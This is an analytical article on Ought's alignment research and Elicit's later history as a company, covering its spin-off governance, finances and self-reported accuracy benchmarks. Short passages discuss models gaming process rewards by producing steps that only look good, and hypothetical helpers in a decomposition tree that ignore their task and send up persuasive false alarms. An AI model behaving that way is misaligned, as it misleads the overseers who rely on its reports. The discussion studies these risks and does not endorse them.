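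Others worried that a better reasoning tool would help people build dangerous AI faster. Ought answered that a tool useful enough to speed up that work would also be very useful for safety research. It monitored Elicit for misuse and intended to favour safety researchers, though it admitted it was not yet serving them very well. The same questioner remained uneasy, because powerful people seldom give enough attention even to foreseeable risks, such as pandemics. Ought's answer also depends on the tool helping safety research more than it helps other AI work. If far more people work on making AI powerful than on making it safe, a tool that helps everyone equally could still widen the gap.

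Ought was concerned with alignment, but it thought building a product suited its research unusually well, because the research needed users who cared about good reasoning and had real problems to solve. It acknowledged that a feature could help users without teaching Ought anything about alignment, and that sometimes the best way to improve Elicit was to use a bigger model. Ought thought it would have found these tradeoffs harder as a for-profit company, which Elicit became in 2023.

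The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a more basic objection on LessWrong in 2022, arguing that most hard problems do not split well. Production lines and competitive markets show that some do, but an alignment method built on splitting has to work for nearly every subproblem, and one failure can ruin the whole effort. He thought human organisations were good evidence because the proposals rely on helpers that imitate people. In a large enough tree of helpers, some helper will ignore its question and send up an alarming message. If the message is persuasive, others will pass it on whether or not it is true.

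Some readers replied that organisations struggle largely because their members want different things, and that copies of one well-meaning helper would not have this problem. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal. Other readers pointed out that groups regularly achieve things no individual could. Neither side had a direct test, and Ought's own experiments were too small to settle the question.

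In the question session, Ought took a more cautious position than the one Wentworth criticized. It worried about using decomposition where it didn't fit, and it saw finding out where it did fit as part of the research. Elicit could be useful even if only some research tasks can be broken down well, but Ought's safety argument depends on the method working for the most important decisions that people might hand to AI.

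### Process supervision after reasoning models

AI developers have since moved largely in the direction Ought feared. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) describes how researchers concentrated on rewards for correct final answers after OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering. The practical reason, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that an outcome reward is easy to compute when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A process reward adds up a score for every step, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. It gives more feedback but is harder to collect and easier for a model to exploit if the developers specify it badly.

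That last weakness complicates Ought's claim that supervising process avoids gaming. A model trained to raise the total of its step scores can learn to produce steps that only look good. Ought had instead proposed separate components, each trained for its own job, with no total score to maximise. That design avoids this problem, but people, or systems they trust, must still be able to recognise good work at each step.

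Outcome rewards have not made process supervision obsolete. *Attention as a Compass* uses process rewards because outcome rewards alone make training inefficient. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) notes that models trained only on outcomes can learn shortcuts unrelated to correct reasoning, and that feedback on every step can make reasoning needlessly long.

Training on outcomes can also teach some of the checking that Ought wanted people to supervise directly. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded models only for their final verdict on a piece of work. Three models still became better at finding the first wrong step in a test of AI agents' work, by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. The gains were smaller and less consistent than in mathematics. An agent may fail because it never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, and then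 there may be no clearly wrong step to find. A literature review can fail in the same way by leaving out an important study.

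## Elicit as a company, 2023–2026

On 25 September 2023, Elicit announced that it had become a company separate from Ought. Ought had sold the intellectual property behind the tool, and most of its staff moved to the new company. Ought kept an equity stake in Elicit.

Elicit raised $9 million in a seed round led by Fifty Years, a venture fund. Individual investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Tom Preston-Werner, a co-founder of GitHub. The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. It kept Ought's mission of scaling up good reasoning with machine learning, "starting with researchers". It had more than 200,000 monthly users.

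### Who approved the sale

Ought's board members, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, made the decision. They described themselves as independent and as having no conflicts of interest in the new company. They took advice from nonprofit lawyers and obtained an independent valuation of the intellectual property.

The board gave two reasons for the sale. A company could raise the money to expand Elicit more easily than a nonprofit could. The board also considered the sale financially prudent for Ought by itself, because of the value of the shares Ought would hold.

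These safeguards mattered because Andreas Stuhlmüller had run Ought and went on to run Elicit, so he had an interest on both sides of the sale. According to ProPublica's records, he was a board member and chief executive of Ought until August 2023, when Evans took over as chief executive. Cotton-Barratt had joined the board in May, four months before the announcement.

Stuhlmüller also had unusual formal power over Ought. Ought's tax return for the year to February 2023 names him as its only member, a role somewhat like a sole shareholder's but without a claim on profits. He alone could elect directors, and he had the right to vote on any sale of all or nearly all of Ought's assets. If those rules still applied in September, the directors who approved the sale depended on him for their seats, and he would lead the buyer. He may also have had to vote on the sale. Ought could have changed the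 rules before then, and the board did not mention a members' vote.

Ought's conflict-of-interest policy required anyone with an interest in a deal to disclose it, and the rest of the board had to judge, without that person present, whether the deal was fair to Ought. An outside valuation was probably the most useful protection, since the obvious danger was that Ought would sell too cheaply. But the board did not publish the valuation, the price or the size of Ought's stake, so donors could not check the terms.

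### What the stake can return

Donors gave Ought about $14.6 million between March 2017 and February 2024, roughly a fifth of it from Open Philanthropy. Their gifts did not give them shares in Elicit. Any money from Ought's stake in Elicit goes to Ought, which as a charity must spend it on charitable work and cannot pay it to donors as profit. Ought's board said Ought might resume its activities if Elicit did well and returned profits to investors.

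The stake can also shrink. Suppose Ought owned 20% of Elicit (an invented figure) before the company raised $22 million in 2025 at a valuation of $100 million. If that valuation includes the new money, the new shares make up 22% of the company and Ought's share falls to 15.6%, worth $15.6 million on paper. Ought could spend that only after selling shares or receiving a payout. Venture investors also commonly have the right to be repaid first when a company is sold, so a low sale price could leave Ought with little or nothing.

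The stake also cannot recover everything the donations paid for. Part of the money went into research on whether people can safely delegate hard thinking to machines. That question would remain open even if Elicit's share price rose, though a profitable Elicit could pay someone to resume the research.

### Ought's money after February 2022

Ought's largest known donation came from the FTX Future Fund, through which the people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX made grants. An EA Forum entry put the donation at $5 million as of July 2022, more than Open Philanthropy's grants to Ought combined. FTX went bankrupt that November.

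Ought received $5,002,325 in contributions in the year to February 2023. The public copy of its tax return omits the donors' names, but the total is so close to $5 million that the Future Fund probably supplied nearly all of it. Spending doubled that year to $3.1 million, including $1.13 million on information technology. Ought had ten employees.

| Year ending | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
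|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | $5,063,386 | $3,124,620 | $5,706,738 |
| February 2024 | $2,159,515 | $2,409,810 | $1,956,145 |
| February 2025 | $8,185,576 | $43,510 | $10,098,211 |

Ought's net assets fell by $3,750,593 in the year to February 2024, but it spent only $250,295 more than it took in. The remaining $3.5 million or so left the accounts in some way other than ordinary spending, and the cause is unexplained.

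Ought may have used the missing $3.5 million to repay FTX's creditors. FTX's bankruptcy estate recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, and it pursued the largest donations first. Ought's liabilities were only $217,117 in February 2023, so it had not recorded a debt of that size, and they were $3,210 a year later. Any repayment had therefore probably finished by then. But no public document ties the missing money to FTX. Ought could instead have corrected an earlier year's accounts, or invested in Elicit and recorded the shares it received at little or no value.

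In July 2023, shortly before the sale, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a recommended grant to Ought of $358,000 for general support. Ought took in $795,267 from its services that year, up from $4,000 the year before. Payments from Elicit's users may explain the increase, but ProPublica's summary of the tax return does not identify the source.

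In the year to February 2025, Ought spent almost nothing and took in $8.19 million, according to Siviq, a website that charts nonprofits' tax filings. The source of this money is unclear. A nonprofit's tax return does not normally count a rise in the value of shares it still holds as revenue, so Elicit's $100 million valuation, announced two days before Ought's financial year ended, probably does not explain it alone. Ought may have received a large donation, or it may have sold some of its Elicit shares, in which case some charitable money has already come back through Elicit.

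Ought still exists but appears to be dormant. Its board expected "minimal" operations for the next few years, and spending of $43,510 fits that. Charity Navigator, a website that rates charities, still lists Ought as a tax-exempt organisation with a mission to study human reasoning and build Elicit, which it no longer does. Ought has shown no public sign of restarting research, although with $10.1 million it could afford to.

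### From literature reviews to a research agent

On 26 February 2025, Elicit announced the $22 million round, led by the venture firms Spark Capital and Footwork. By then more than 400,000 researchers were using Elicit each month. The company planned to expand beyond academic research and help organisations make decisions based on evidence. It argued that AI could reshape the economy as early as 2027 and that institutions lacked the tools to reason through such a change.

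Elicit introduced an application programming interface (API) on 3 March 2026, according to a copy of its blog kept by Longterm Wiki. Developers could use it to search Elicit's collection of more than 138 million papers and generate reports without opening the website. In July Elicit promoted the API together with a server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI agents to call outside tools.

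Elicit formally launched its own Research Agent on 4 August 2026, having already announced a more powerful version at the end of June. The agent searches scientific databases, public data and a user's own documents. It can produce reports, slides, calculations and bioinformatics analyses, whereas in 2022 Elicit produced one-sentence summaries. In *Introducing Routines*, Annamalai (2026) described a feature that runs the agent on a daily or weekly schedule. A user might ask it to look every Monday for new evidence on a cancer therapy and revise a summary if the findings change the conclusions.

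In October 2026, Elicit claimed on its homepage to be "trusted by over 5 million researchers". The company did not define this figure, which could include everyone who has ever signed up. It is not a monthly figure, so it does not show that use has grown more than tenfold since early 2025.

### How well Elicit finds and reads papers

Elicit has published several tests of its own accuracy. *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs* (Prasad, August 2026) tested Elicit and four general web search services on 5,486 questions from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, each with an expert-made list of the papers needed to answer it. The score was average recall, measured as the share of each question's listed papers that a service found.

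| | First 10 results | First 20 results | First 50 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit | 39.1% | 48.3% | 60.3% |
| Perplexity | 35.7% | – | – |
| Brave | 31.9% | – | – |
| Parallel | 29.2% | – | – |
| Exa | 29.1% | 34.8% | 40.3% |

Elicit advertised the result in the last column, 60.3% against 40.3% for "the next-best system". But Exa was the only rival scored there, and it had come last on the first ten results. The others returned too few papers to score. Perplexity and Parallel allow at most 20 results per search, and Prasad then had to remove papers published after each question was written. On the first ten results, where Perplexity still qualified, Elicit led by about three percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.4), which is a small lead but unlikely to be due to chance.

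Prasad made some effort to be fair to the web services, for example by restricting them to academic sources, but they were not built mainly for this job. In July, Elicit had compared itself with five other search systems on the same benchmark. The best of those found 47.4% of the experts' papers in its first 50 results, so Elicit's lead was about 13 points rather than 20.

Even by its best figure, Elicit missed about two-fifths of the experts' papers in its first 50 results. This may not matter for a quick answer if the papers it found support the same conclusion. It matters much more in a systematic review, which is supposed to find every relevant study. The experts' lists are also imperfect, and a search gets no credit for finding a useful paper they overlooked.

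In May 2026, Elicit reported much higher scores from a test on 994 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for careful reviews of medical evidence. Elicit's search found 95% of the relevant studies, and its data extraction was 96% accurate. The 95% does not contradict the 60.3%, because searching for a systematic review is a different task from putting the best papers in the first 50 results. Even at 96% accuracy, a reviewer who used Elicit to extract ten facts from each of 50 studies would have about 20 errors among the 500 facts, and would not know in advance where they were.

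All of these accuracy figures come from Elicit, which chose the benchmarks and rivals and has a commercial interest in the results. Guidance for health librarians on the University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki says that Elicit may support their work but that its underlying technology raises concerns about accuracy, transparency and rigour. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (2026), a cardiology study in *European Heart Journal – Digital Health*, is an example of a more independent kind of test. It compared four AI-assisted tools with a conventional one on realistic clinical research questions, using a blinded list of references that experts had validated. This design also tests whether a tool finds the key references, whereas recall on BioASQ counts a landmark trial and a minor paper on the same list equally.

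### Checking the agent's work

Elicit's product retains parts of Ought's idea of process supervision. It cites particular sentences in the source for each AI-generated claim, so a user can compare the two in seconds. The company describes its systematic review tool as "traceable, and auditable at every step". A user can also open the agent's session for a scheduled task, inspect its sources and question a finding.

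Elicit's collaboration features also continue Ought's earlier interest in how people divide a task. Mohanty and Annamalai (2026), in *AI-powered research is now multiplayer*, presented "Skills", which let researchers write down a method for the agent to follow, such as which sources to check and which questions to ask, and share it with colleagues. On the more expensive plans, teams can also work in the same session and see a document's full edit history.

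These features make it easier to catch a false statement than a missing one. A user can check a citation to see whether a paper supports a sentence in the report, but not whether the agent overlooked a better paper or wrongly decided that a new trial did not change the conclusions. Catching those mistakes requires examining the search and the decisions about what to leave out, which a busy user with a finished report may not do. When another program calls Elicit through the API, no one may be looking at the intermediate steps.

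The checks also come after the work is done, whereas Ought had wanted judgments of individual steps to shape the system itself. Elicit may do some of this internally, but letting users inspect sources does not show that it does. Like Ought, Elicit relies on other companies' general-purpose models, whose training it does not control. In December 2025 Elicit reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 extracted data and wrote reports with fewer hallucinations than models from Google and OpenAI.

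### Safety research as a purpose

In July 2023 the Future of Life Institute still described Ought as a lab that promoted process supervision to avoid risks from badly specified goals and opaque AI systems. Elicit dropped that language when it became a company. In its 2023 announcement, it mentioned AI alignment only as an area of expertise of some of its investors. In its 2025 funding announcement, it focused on helping institutions cope with rapid change caused by AI, which is related to safety but is not research on making AI systems safe.

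By 2026 Elicit was pursuing drug companies in particular. In April it said it had held more than 500 conversations with large pharmaceutical firms and outside advisers, and in August it published a benchmark for decisions in drug development. Its homepage lists uses in fields including academia, government, medical devices and consumer goods, but not AI safety. Safety researchers can use Elicit like anyone else, but the company has not publicly committed to serving them first, which Ought said in 2022 it intended to do.
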